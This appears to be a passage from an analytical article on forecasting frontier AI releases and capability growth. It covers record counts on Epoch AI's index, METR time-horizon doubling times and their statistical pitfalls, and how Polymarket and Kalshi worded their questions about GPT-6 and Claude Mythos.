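| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.55 | 154.98 | July edition only |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.85 | 156.22 | Yes |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | 156.22 | 156.49 | Yes |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91 | 158.55 | Yes |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 158.63 | 158.67 | Yes |
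| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 161.71 | Yes |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 | 162.48 | September edition only |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | None | None | Unknown |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | None | 169 at launch | Yes |

Ten of the thirteen models clearly set records. Whether the other three did depends on the edition or on a missing score. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.83 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro in the July edition but 0.09 behind it in the September edition, and a later estimate on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* still ranks it second at its release. Claude Fable 5 was not a record in July but became one in September.

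Fable 5.1 has no score in either edition. SentiSense reports that the best score before Astra's was 163, about half a point above Fable 5's score on 1 September. The 163 could be Fable 5.1's score or a small revision of Fable 5's.

An analyst should take all the scores from one edition where possible. With Astra added, either edition gives 11 records, but the two sets differ. The count reaches its maximum of 13 only if Fable 5.1 set a record and the analyst keeps every model that held a record in any edition.

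Those 11 models came out on fewer dates, because OpenAI released two record-setting models on the same day three times. The September edition gives 8 record dates, or 9 if Fable 5.1 set a record on 1 September.

A stricter rule counts a model only if it scores at least 2 points more than the last model counted. With GPT-5 as the starting point, five models qualify in the September edition: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Astra. GPT-5.2 Pro qualifies by just 0.01 points. It falls short in the July edition, but GPT-5.3 Codex qualifies instead, so the count is still five. Starting the list with GPT-5 Pro, the first record of the year, and counting it automatically gives six.

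Finally, an analyst could count only new whole-numbered generations of GPT. There was one, GPT-6.

Other indices would give different counts. A list based on the Artificial Analysis index, for example, would leave out Astra, which only tied for first place there.

### From a count to a probability

If releases arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next 30 days is 1 − e^(−n × 30/365), where n is the number of releases counted in the year.

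| What the analyst counts | Count for the year | Expected in 30 days | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models in the table | 13 | 1.07 | 66% |
| Record-setting models, September edition | 11 | 0.90 | 60% |
| Record dates, including 1 September | 9 | 0.74 | 52% |
| Record dates, September edition | 8 | 0.66 | 48% |
| Gains of at least 2 points, starting with GPT-5 Pro | 6 | 0.49 | 39% |
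| Gains of at least 2 points, starting from GPT-5 | 5 | 0.41 | 34% |
| New GPT generations | 1 | 0.08 | 8% |

Counting models helps forecast how many entries a tracker will gain, which matters to someone who has to test them. But it overstates the chance of a new record within 30 days, because the formula treats GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as independent events even though OpenAI released them together. To estimate that chance, the analyst should count release dates, which gives 48% instead of 60%.

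The 2-point count suits a forecast of clear progress, because a gain that large is less likely to disappear when Epoch AI re-estimates the scores. GPT-5.2 Pro is a borderline case even under this rule.

The 8% in the last row is the chance that OpenAI starts a new numbered generation, such as GPT-7, regardless of the model's capabilities. It is almost certainly too high for the month after GPT-6 came out. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 after 877 days, and GPT-6 followed GPT-5 after 392 days.

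The rates are also uncertain because they rest on few events. The standard 95% interval for a count of 8 runs from about 3.5 to 15.8 a year, which puts the chance of a release within 30 days between 25% and 73%. This range is much wider than the difference between the estimates from counting models and counting dates.

A period that ends on a release date also inflates the count. If the year had ended one day earlier, the counts of 11, 8, 5 and 1 would have been 10, 7, 4 and 0, and the estimated chance of a new GPT generation would have been zero. Analysts should therefore choose the period before they look at the dates. The estimate also depends on the period's length. From GPT-4's release to Astra's, the lead changed on 18 dates in 1,269 days, which gives only a 35% chance of a new leader within 30 days.

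### Releases bunch together, but records don't

If the release rate is constant, the variance of the monthly counts (how widely they spread around their average) should be about equal to that average. A larger variance suggests releases come in bunches, and a smaller one suggests they are evenly spaced. The next table shows this check for the ten full months from October 2025 to July 2026, using the September edition. The second column counts all the models Epoch AI scored. The third merges models that one developer released on the same day.

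| Month | Models | Launches | Record dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| November | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| December | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| January 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| February | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| March | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| April | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| May | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| June | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| July | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Variance | 16.0 | 11.4 | 0.23 |
| Variance ÷ average | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

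For models, the variance of the release counts is 2.5 times the average. A constant release rate would produce a ratio that high less than 1% of the time. Part of the excess comes from counting models in the same product line separately, such as the three versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI released on one day. Counting each such group as one release lowers the ratio to 2.0, but a constant rate would still produce a ratio that high only about 3% of the time.

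The pace also rose during the period, from 20 launches in the first five months to 36 in the last five. Some of that increase may be due to Epoch AI testing more models, but a forecaster who used the ten-month average in August would probably have expected too few launches.

A more popular explanation for bunching is that companies time releases around what their rivals are doing. xAI's Grok 4.1 set a record on the LMArena leaderboard on 17 November 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 beat it the next day, by 1,501 points to 1,483. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* notes that people in the industry disagree about whether the timing was deliberate, and that Google had probably set its date well before xAI's announcement. The Signal (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 within hours of an OpenAI announcement about the forthcoming Astra. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2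 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

Coincidences are common with this many launches, so these cases are only suggestive. The 56 launches in the table form 1,393 pairs from different developers. If each launch had fallen on a random day of the 304-day period, about 4.6 of those pairs would have shared a date on average. Five did, including Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 February and OpenAI and Meta on 9 July. Because developers rarely launch at weekends, the number expected by chance is slightly higher than 4.6. The same-day launches therefore give no evidence that companies time their releases against each other, though five pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

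Record dates show the opposite pattern. No month had more than one, and the variance of the monthly counts is only a third of their average. If seven dates fell at random across ten months, they would all land in different months only about 6% of the time. This regularity makes sense because each record raises the score the next model has to beat, and the leading developers need time to train something better.

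### How long a leader stays on top

Epoch AI found that the 17 models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, but Epoch AI counts that takeover as the first of the 17.

The figure assumes the record rule with a margin of zero, and it counts only the best model on each date.

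The longest leads after GPT-4's were o1's at 98 days, o1-mini's at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 84. With a required gain of at least 2 points, nine models qualify after GPT-4 and before Astra in the September edition with Astra added. They stayed on top for a median of 103 days, about twice the seven weeks found with a margin of zero. Forecasters who quote the seven-week figure should therefore also state the margin.

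The lengths of these leads show more clearly why a constant rate fails. The September edition contains 17 leads, from Claude 3 Opus to Fable 5. They lasted 54 days on average, and Astra ended the last one after 86 days. If leads ended at a constant rate, about 23% would end within two weeks, but none did.

| Days since the last record | Leads that had lasted that long | Leads that ended in the next 30 days | Share |
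|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 30 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| 60 | 5 | 3 | 60% |

A constant rate with a 54-day average would give 43% in every row. A forecaster using it would overestimate the chance of a new record just after the last one and underestimate it a month later. The counts are small. If Fable 5.1 did take the lead on 1 September, it kept it for only two days, which would raise the first share to 22%, still about half the constant-rate figure.

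### Pauses and government orders

Some changes in the release rate come from decisions that past release dates can't predict. In June 2026, a US government order took Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* reports that emergency talks on 15 June ended without an agreement to lift the controls, although officials were reportedly open to restoring access if Anthropic resolved their concern. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview.

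A forecast of general availability made in mid-June should have been well below the base rate while government controls remained in place. It should also have allowed for several delayed models coming out soon after the government lifted the controls. A forecast that counted limited previews would have changed much less.

OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models complicates the estimate, because OpenAI accounted for 6 of the 8 record dates. Excluding those 6 lowers the rate to 2 a year and the chance of a new record within 30 days from 48% to 15%. The chance during a pause would probably be higher than 15%, because OpenAI would no longer be raising the record its rivals have to beat.

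A forecaster who isn't sure whether a pause will happen can weight the two cases. With a 25% chance that OpenAI releases nothing for the whole 30 days, the estimate is 0.75 × 48% + 0.25 × 15% ≈ 40%. News reports, company statements and prices on release markets can help the forecaster choose the weight.

The length of a pause also matters. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's was brief, but a pause in training can affect releases months after it ends, because models still in training when it began will be late.

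### Waits that have not ended

Forecasters often want to know how long after a model is announced it will be released. Averaging the waits of only the models already released gives too short an estimate, because the models with the longest waits are the most likely to still be pending.

Suppose an analyst follows five announced models. Three came out 10, 20 and 30 days after they were announced. The fourth is still unreleased after 50 days, and the developer shelved the fifth after 60 days. The three completed waits average 20 days and none is longer than 30, so judging by those three alone, a new announcement looks almost certain to lead to a release within a month.

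When all five models are included, the share released within 30 days is only 60% (three of five). The five waits total 170 days, and three of them ended in a release, so the estimated average wait is about 57 days. Dividing total waiting time by the number of releases is the standard way to estimate an average wait when some waits are unfinished and the release rate is constant.

Longer forecasts need to treat the pending and shelved models differently. The pending model may still come out, so the analyst knows only that its wait is longer than 50 days. The shelved model, like GPT-6.1 Astra, will probably never come out. Treating it as pending would imply that every announced model is eventually released. A better forecast estimates the chance of cancellation separately. In the example, the developer cancelled one of the four models whose outcome is known, but four is far too few for a reliable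 rate.

The same problem affects estimates of how long leaders stay on top. On 1 September, Fable 5 had led for 84 days, longer than 13 of the 16 finished leads, which averaged 52 days. Adding its 84 days to the total but still dividing by 16, because its lead hadn't ended, raises the estimate to 57 days. Epoch AI did something similar in its July table, measuring GPT-5.5 Pro's lead up to the latest data and noting that it could last longer.

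### How the rates did in autumn 2026

An analyst who calculated these rates on 3 September could have tested them over the next 76 days, up to Google's release of Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

If new GPT generations are released at an average rate of one a year, there is an 81% chance that none will be released in a given 76-day period. None was released in the 76 days observed, but this only weakly supports the estimate, because almost any low rate would also have made that result likely.

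A rate of eight record dates a year would mean an average of 1.7 in 76 days, with a 19% chance of none. Epoch AI's later page for Claude Opus 4.6 lists 173 as the best ECI score of any model, 4 points above Astra's launch score. Re-estimation could explain some of the difference, since the same page puts Claude Opus 4.5 about 2 points higher than in the September edition, Opus 4.6 about 1 point higher and Gemini 3 Pro about the same. These shifts are smaller than 4 points, so at least one later model has probably beaten Astra. That fits the forecast, but so would any number of record dates from zero to four, a range that has a 97% chance of occurring in 76 days at this rate.

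Astra's launch score was also a reason to expect a slow start. It was well above Epoch AI's trend line, which doesn't reach 169 until about 7 December. Typical leading models released in September or October would have fallen short of the record, no matter how many there were.

TecAdmin's list shows Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba making six launches in ten days in November 2025. This cluster is weak evidence of a faster pace or deliberate timing. At the average pace of October 2025 to July 2026, a given ten-day period would have 1.8 launches on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time. But people noticed these ten days because they were so busy, and a year contains 36 such periods. Even at a constant rate, about one year in three would include at least one period with six or more launches.

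## Estimating how fast capability grows

The second forecast made from a release tracker is how fast capability is growing, which is the slope of a line fitted to models' scores and release dates. ECI scores can be plotted as they are, which gives a rate in points a year. A time horizon that keeps doubling would make a steepening curve, so analysts plot its logarithm, which turns steady doubling into a straight line:

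log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

If dates are in days, b is the number of doublings a day and 1/b is the doubling time.

### Which models go into the fit

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted METR's original trend line. They measured 12 frontier and 4 near-frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240).

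That interval is much narrower, in relative terms, than the interval for any single model's horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so a suite that happens to be easy raises every horizon together. This shifts the trend line up but barely changes its slope. METR is therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon.

Kwa and colleagues used the day the developer first publicly announced a model as its release date. The original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available to test, so METR tested the closest available substitutes and gave them the originals' dates. If the substitutes were better than the originals, the early scores are too high and the true growth was somewhat faster than the line shows.

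METR's later fits also track the most capable models. Of the 14 models that METR re-estimated on a new task suite in January 2026, it classed 11 as state of the art. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 ECI points a year describes the frontier too, so neither rate measures how fast the typical new model is improving.

### How the start date changes the rate

METR's January table gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit goes. The last two columns below project forward from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes at each rate. The final column uses METR's figure of 167 working hours in a month.

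| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 | Wait for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours | 1.2 years |

The slowest rate soon proved too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 14.5 hours. In March it corrected an error and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

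The fastest rate is not necessarily the best estimate, because a short window contains few models and one unusual model can change the slope a lot. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR's first estimate for the period since 2024 used only six data points. The same post says that growth has sped up but will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of developers' compute spending.

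The growth rate on ECI also depends on where the window starts. In Epoch AI's September data, models set new records on seven dates between October 2025 and June 2026. A line fitted through the best model on each date rises by 18.3 points a year. Adding GPT-5, which came out two months before the first of those dates, lowers the rate to 16.7. Epoch AI's own window, which starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024, gives a rate of 14.

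Across METR's three windows, the doubling time gets shorter with each later start. If growth had followed one exponential curve since 2019, all three would have given the same doubling time, apart from noise. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, but that comparison used only models released up to March 2025. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, because the data showed no sign of the slowdown that would indicate where the curve levels off.

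Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that it had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

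Differences in subject matter could also explain why ECI and METR's time horizon show different rates of recent growth. METR's tasks are mostly software work, while ECI covers a wider range. If 5 ECI points correspond roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, ECI's growth of 14 points a year means a doubling about every 130 days, compared with METR's 89 days over a similar period.

Analysts can guard against choosing a time window that suits their conclusion by starting it at a specific event, as Epoch AI did with reasoning models, and by publishing the result for at least one other start date. The recent growth rate is usually the better guide for a forecast a few months ahead, but a forecast several years ahead should give more weight to the possibility that growth returns to its longer-run average.

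### How new tasks change the rate

METR's January revision changed the tasks as well as the models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53 others, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. Both estimates cover the same period, so the start date can't explain the difference. Compared with the old suite, horizons on the new suite are shorter for the oldest models and longer for the newer ones, which makes the trend line steeper.

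| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on the January suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different trend. The sets of models also differ a little. The harness changed at the same time, but this had only a small effect.

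The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the long trend is robust. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their old horizons in both fits. The oldest models strongly influence the slope, so reusing their horizons made the two results likely to agree.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the January suite as nearly saturated and in need of longer tasks. METR's update of 20 November added longer tasks and more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that in one of the new tasks, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

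The doubling time reported with the new suite is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is tenfold growth in a year. Progress seems faster than January's 131 days for models since 2023 suggested, but slower than the 89 days for models since 2024 suggested. Neither comparison is reliable, because the tasks changed and the newer fit can include models released after January. To isolate the effect of the tasks, an analyst would need to fit the same models over the same period on both suites.

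### The bias from keeping only the best scores

A list of record-setting models tends to include models that were lucky in testing. Suppose two models are equally able, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The expected average is the true level and the expected gap is 2σ/√π, so the higher score is expected to be σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, above the true level.

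The excess grows with the number of models. The table converts the excess into ECI points using a standard deviation of 1.8, the value implied by GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval.

| Equally able models tested | Expected excess in the best score (standard deviations) | ECI points | Days of progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.8 | 48 |
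| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 72 |

These figures probably overstate the bias in ECI, because part of each model's error comes from errors in the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, which affect similar models in similar ways. Only errors that differ between models can make one score higher than another by luck.

The bias matters most over short periods. The leads in Epoch AI's September data lasted 54 days on average, and at 14 points a year the frontier rises by only 2.1 points in that time. This is little more than one standard deviation, so luck can easily determine which of two successive leaders gets the record. Over two years, the frontier rises by 28 points, and a bias of one or two points hardly matters.

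A constant bias doesn't affect the estimated growth rate. If evaluators test four equally able leaders every year, each year's best score is too high by about the same amount. The slope is wrong only if the bias changes, for example because evaluators test more models. Epoch AI scored 21 models released between October 2025 and February 2026, and 43 released in the next five months. Most were well below the frontier, but if the number of equally able leaders also doubled, from two to four, that would add about 0.8 points to the apparent progress, compared with real growth of roughly 6 points in five months. A rise from two to ten leaders over five years would add only about 0.35 points a year.

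METR's horizons are more exposed to this bias because their errors have grown. If METR's intervals are 95% intervals, the January interval for GPT-5 implies a standard deviation of about half a doubling, and the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 implies almost a whole doubling. If the errors were independent, the longest measured horizon among four equally able models would be about 1.4 times the true value with GPT-5's standard deviation and about twice the true value with Opus 4.6's. These errors are highly correlated, so the true bias is smaller, but larger errors for the newest models can still make growth look faster than it is.

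The best remedy is to run the test again on the record-setting model and use only the second score. The first score is likely to be too high because it helped select the model, whereas fresh runs have no such bias. But retesting on the same tasks can't correct for a model that happens to suit them. An alternative that needs no retesting is to fit the line to every model within a few points of the leader, which gives less weight to one lucky result.

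### What a different release date does

Errors in dates matter more when capability is growing quickly. If the horizon doubles every T months, moving a model's date by d months changes its position relative to the trend by a factor of 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of four months, a two-month error changes it by a factor of about 1.4. The factor is 1.24 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, and 1.6 if it doubles every 89 days.

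Limited previews now make gaps of this size common. Claude Mythos Preview came 63 days before the public could use a model of its class. METR dates models by their first public announcement, so it would assign that level of ability to the preview date. An economist might prefer the date when the public gained access.

Using preview dates rather than release dates distorts the growth rate only if a list mixes the two. Suppose five models are released four months apart, each with twice the horizon of the one before. If an analyst dates the last model by its preview, two months before release, the fitted doubling time falls from 4 months to 3.6. With ten models, it falls only to 3.9.

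In the smaller example, one inconsistent date shortens the doubling time by as much as the drop from four months in METR's original chart, as Newsroom America describes it, to 3.6 months in November. A difference this small should not count as evidence of acceleration until someone has checked the dates and the models, though this does not mean that METR mixed its dates.

### A test on past data

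A line that fits past scores closely can still predict new ones badly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods by withholding later models' scores and trying to predict them.

The study used 38 models with results on six benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and following instructions. Three of the six methods started from a model's release date, and the other three from its training compute. For each starting point, one method predicted the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. The other two first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted that to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve.

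These two general measures were Elo, a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, and PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date and divided them into four roughly equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points of benchmark score.

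| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date combined with PC-1, a general measure of ability, did best. This is encouraging for trackers, because release dates are public and compute figures often aren't. But the advantage comes from PC-1. Without it, compute did slightly better than release date.

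The definition of a frontier model affected these results in two ways. Pimpale and colleagues used a record rule, but when they forecast from compute, they compared each model with those that used less compute instead of with earlier ones, so the two columns can cover different frontier models. The rule also left few models to test, and some groups had none on a given benchmark. With so few models, small differences in the table, such as 11.9 against 12.5, could easily be due to chance.

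The test covered forecasts only one group of models ahead, so it provides little evidence about forecasts several years out. It also used ordinary benchmarks, whereas the paper's main forecasts were for agents that use tools to complete longer tasks. For those forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, because Elo ratings were available for almost all public frontier models.

They predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, using a simple harness, and 87% using the most effective harnesses. The 33-point gap is more than three times the error of their chosen method in the back-test. A forecast of an agent's score that doesn't specify the harness therefore omits something that matters more than which of the better statistical methods was used.

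### Too few long tasks

The most damaging criticism of METR's chart as a forecasting tool is that its newest points are based on very few tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In an interview with Lee, METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might move Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20. At a four-month doubling time, the difference between 8 and 20 hours is more than five months of progress.

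More long tasks would help, but having people attempt them is expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many skilled programmers can't take that much time away from their jobs. The November update has longer tasks, but their reported lengths are therefore estimates.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals, most of whom attended leading universities. They succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original suite. METR calculated each task's length from the successful attempts alone, which makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are.

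Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the level of the trend much more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in these estimates. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the estimates could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. By comparison, moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half.

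This helps anyone who wants only the growth rate. It helps less with predicting when AI will reach a particular horizon, because a factor of 2.3 moves that date by almost five months at a four-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler also raises a problem that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, and therefore the horizons of the newest models. Real growth would then be faster than the chart shows.

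In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance. This is a fair objection to using the chart to predict which jobs AI can take over, but a weaker one to the growth rate, since Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at 80% success (204 days) as at 50% (207 days). METR expects similar trends at higher success rates but would need many more tasks to measure them well.

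### Benchmark tasks and real research work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while much real work has neither. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam finds that at an 80% success rate, models complete research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps by comparing these figures with the horizons estimated from ECI scores.

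METR accepts much of this criticism. It says its horizons describe work by someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A similar difference at OpenAI would explain much of the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of about 2 to 7. Some of the remainder may come from converting ECI scores into horizons, which extrapolates beyond the models METR has measured.

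Whether the gap is growing matters more to a forecaster than its size. If the time horizon on real work is always 1/33 of the benchmark horizon, both grow at the same rate, and real work lags by about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found some support for a constant gap. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. Naam disagrees, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

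Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The horizons below come from fitting an S-shaped curve to each month's two rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
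|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents' performance on real research work at OpenAI improved almost as fast as on METR's benchmark when measured at 50% success but, as Naam found, far more slowly at 80%. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. The agents seem to have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

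The mix of tasks also affects these rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the average success rate will understate the progress. A forecast of when AI can take over research should therefore specify the type of task and the success rate it requires, and use METR's doubling time only as a starting point.

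## Wording forecast questions and maintaining the list

Anyone who writes a forecast question makes the same choices as someone who keeps a release tracker, but has to make them before the event. Prediction markets are a good place to see how those choices turn out, because traders lose money when they misread a rule. Polymarket and Kalshi both run questions about AI releases. On both, a Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

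Disputes over wording also arise in forecast questions outside AI. The law firm Steptoe describes a Kalshi question about who would perform at the Super Bowl. Traders had staked millions of dollars, and the answer for the rapper Cardi B depended on what counted as performing. "Release" and "frontier model" are at least as open to interpretation.

### Polymarket's GPT-6 question

Under Polymarket's rules, copied in Struct's *Will GPT-6 be released by June 30, 2026?*, GPT-6 counts as released only if OpenAI launches it and announces it as open to the public. An open beta or a waiting list that anyone can join qualifies, but a closed beta or other private access does not. The waiting-list clause is generous because a company could open a list and admit very few people before the deadline.

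A model qualifies if its name includes GPT-6, or if people recognise it as the successor to GPT-5 in the way GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3. The rules don't specify who has to recognise it. They exclude GPT-5.5 and similar names, so the question is about a new generation rather than a more capable model. GPT-5.5 Pro had no effect on the answer, even though it set an ECI record in April 2026.

Polymarket defined the unit very differently in its question about GPT-5.6. The rules Struct shows for it include GPT-5.7 and later point releases, cheaper "Mini" and "Nano" versions, and specialised models such as Codex, but exclude GPT-6. A small, cheap model could therefore have settled the question, even though a much stronger one called GPT-6 could not.

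### One Mythos launch, two answers

A single clause can change when a forecast question settles. Polymarket opened its Claude Mythos question after the March 2026 leak. The April preview for selected partners did not count because the rules exclude private access. The question settled Yes when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

Whether Fable 5 qualified depends on which copy of the rules is used. In May, according to Struct's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, a model had to be named Claude Mythos or be confirmed as the leaked model by Anthropic or credible reporting. Fable 5 had a different name, and the leaked model was presumably Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never opened to the public. The best argument for Yes under this wording is that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, whose name qualifies.

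A broader version of the rules makes the answer easy. It accepts any model that Anthropic officially describes as "Mythos-class" or similar, and Anthropic used that term for Fable 5. The surviving copies only partly show when this version appeared:

| Date of copy | Contract | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| May | The whole series | Name, or the same leaked model |
| 9 June | Release by 15 June | Name, or the same leaked model |
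| 10 June | Another contract in the series | Name, or "Mythos-class" |
| 13 June | Release by 9 June | Name, or "Mythos-class" |

None of these copies has an amendment notice or gives the date of a change. Polymarket may have rewritten the rules around the time of the launch, or it may have used broader rules for some contracts from the start. The broad wording was in use by 10 June (Struct, 2026). The copy of 13 June, in Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026), dates from after the launch, so it can't show what traders had agreed to beforehand. The difference in wording may not have changed the result. The copy of 9 June still has the narrow wording, and it lists trades in the 15 June contract at 99.9 cents (Struct, 2026).

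Kalshi's traders reached the opposite conclusion about the same launch. The rule there requires a model "called Mythos" to be released publicly, outside a closed beta, though access may require an expensive subscription. Anthropic had released Fable publicly but restricted access to Mythos, so neither model qualified. Octagon AI (2026) reports that all eight of Kalshi's contracts fell by at least 60 percentage points that day. The contract for a release before 1 August dropped from 89% to 7%.

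*Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) follows the Kalshi contracts to early September. Those with deadlines of 15 June, 1 July, 1 August and 1 September had all settled No. By then Kalshi had a second question, about the next model in the Mythos tier. It counted models named Mythos or Fable, except Fable 5.

| Question | What had to reach the public | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, Mythos by 9 June | The leaked model, or a "Mythos" or "Mythos-class" model | Yes, on Fable 5 |
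| Kalshi, Mythos before 15 June | A model called Mythos | No |
| Kalshi, next Mythos-tier model before 1 October | A later model named Mythos or Fable | Yes, on Fable 5.1 |

Anyone who combines forecasts from several platforms should therefore compare the rules first. On 9 June, contracts for a Mythos release by mid-June traded at 99.9% on Polymarket and 1% on Kalshi. Their average, about 50%, would have been a poor forecast of either outcome.

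Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to vetted organisations. Kalshi's contract for a public Mythos before 2027 traded between 13 and 39 cents within an hour. Hari estimates its value by splitting the question in two. If there is an 85% chance that Anthropic releases another Mythos-tier model in time, and one public launch in four has the Mythos name, the chance of Yes is 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 21%. The one-in-four figure is a guess, but the method is sound because it separates what the developer will build from what it will call the product.

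Access could still cause disputes. Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2, released in November, through a security product. Kalshi's rule accepts a "high-cost subscription tier" but leaves open whether a product sold only to enterprises counts as one.

### Mistakes in the rules

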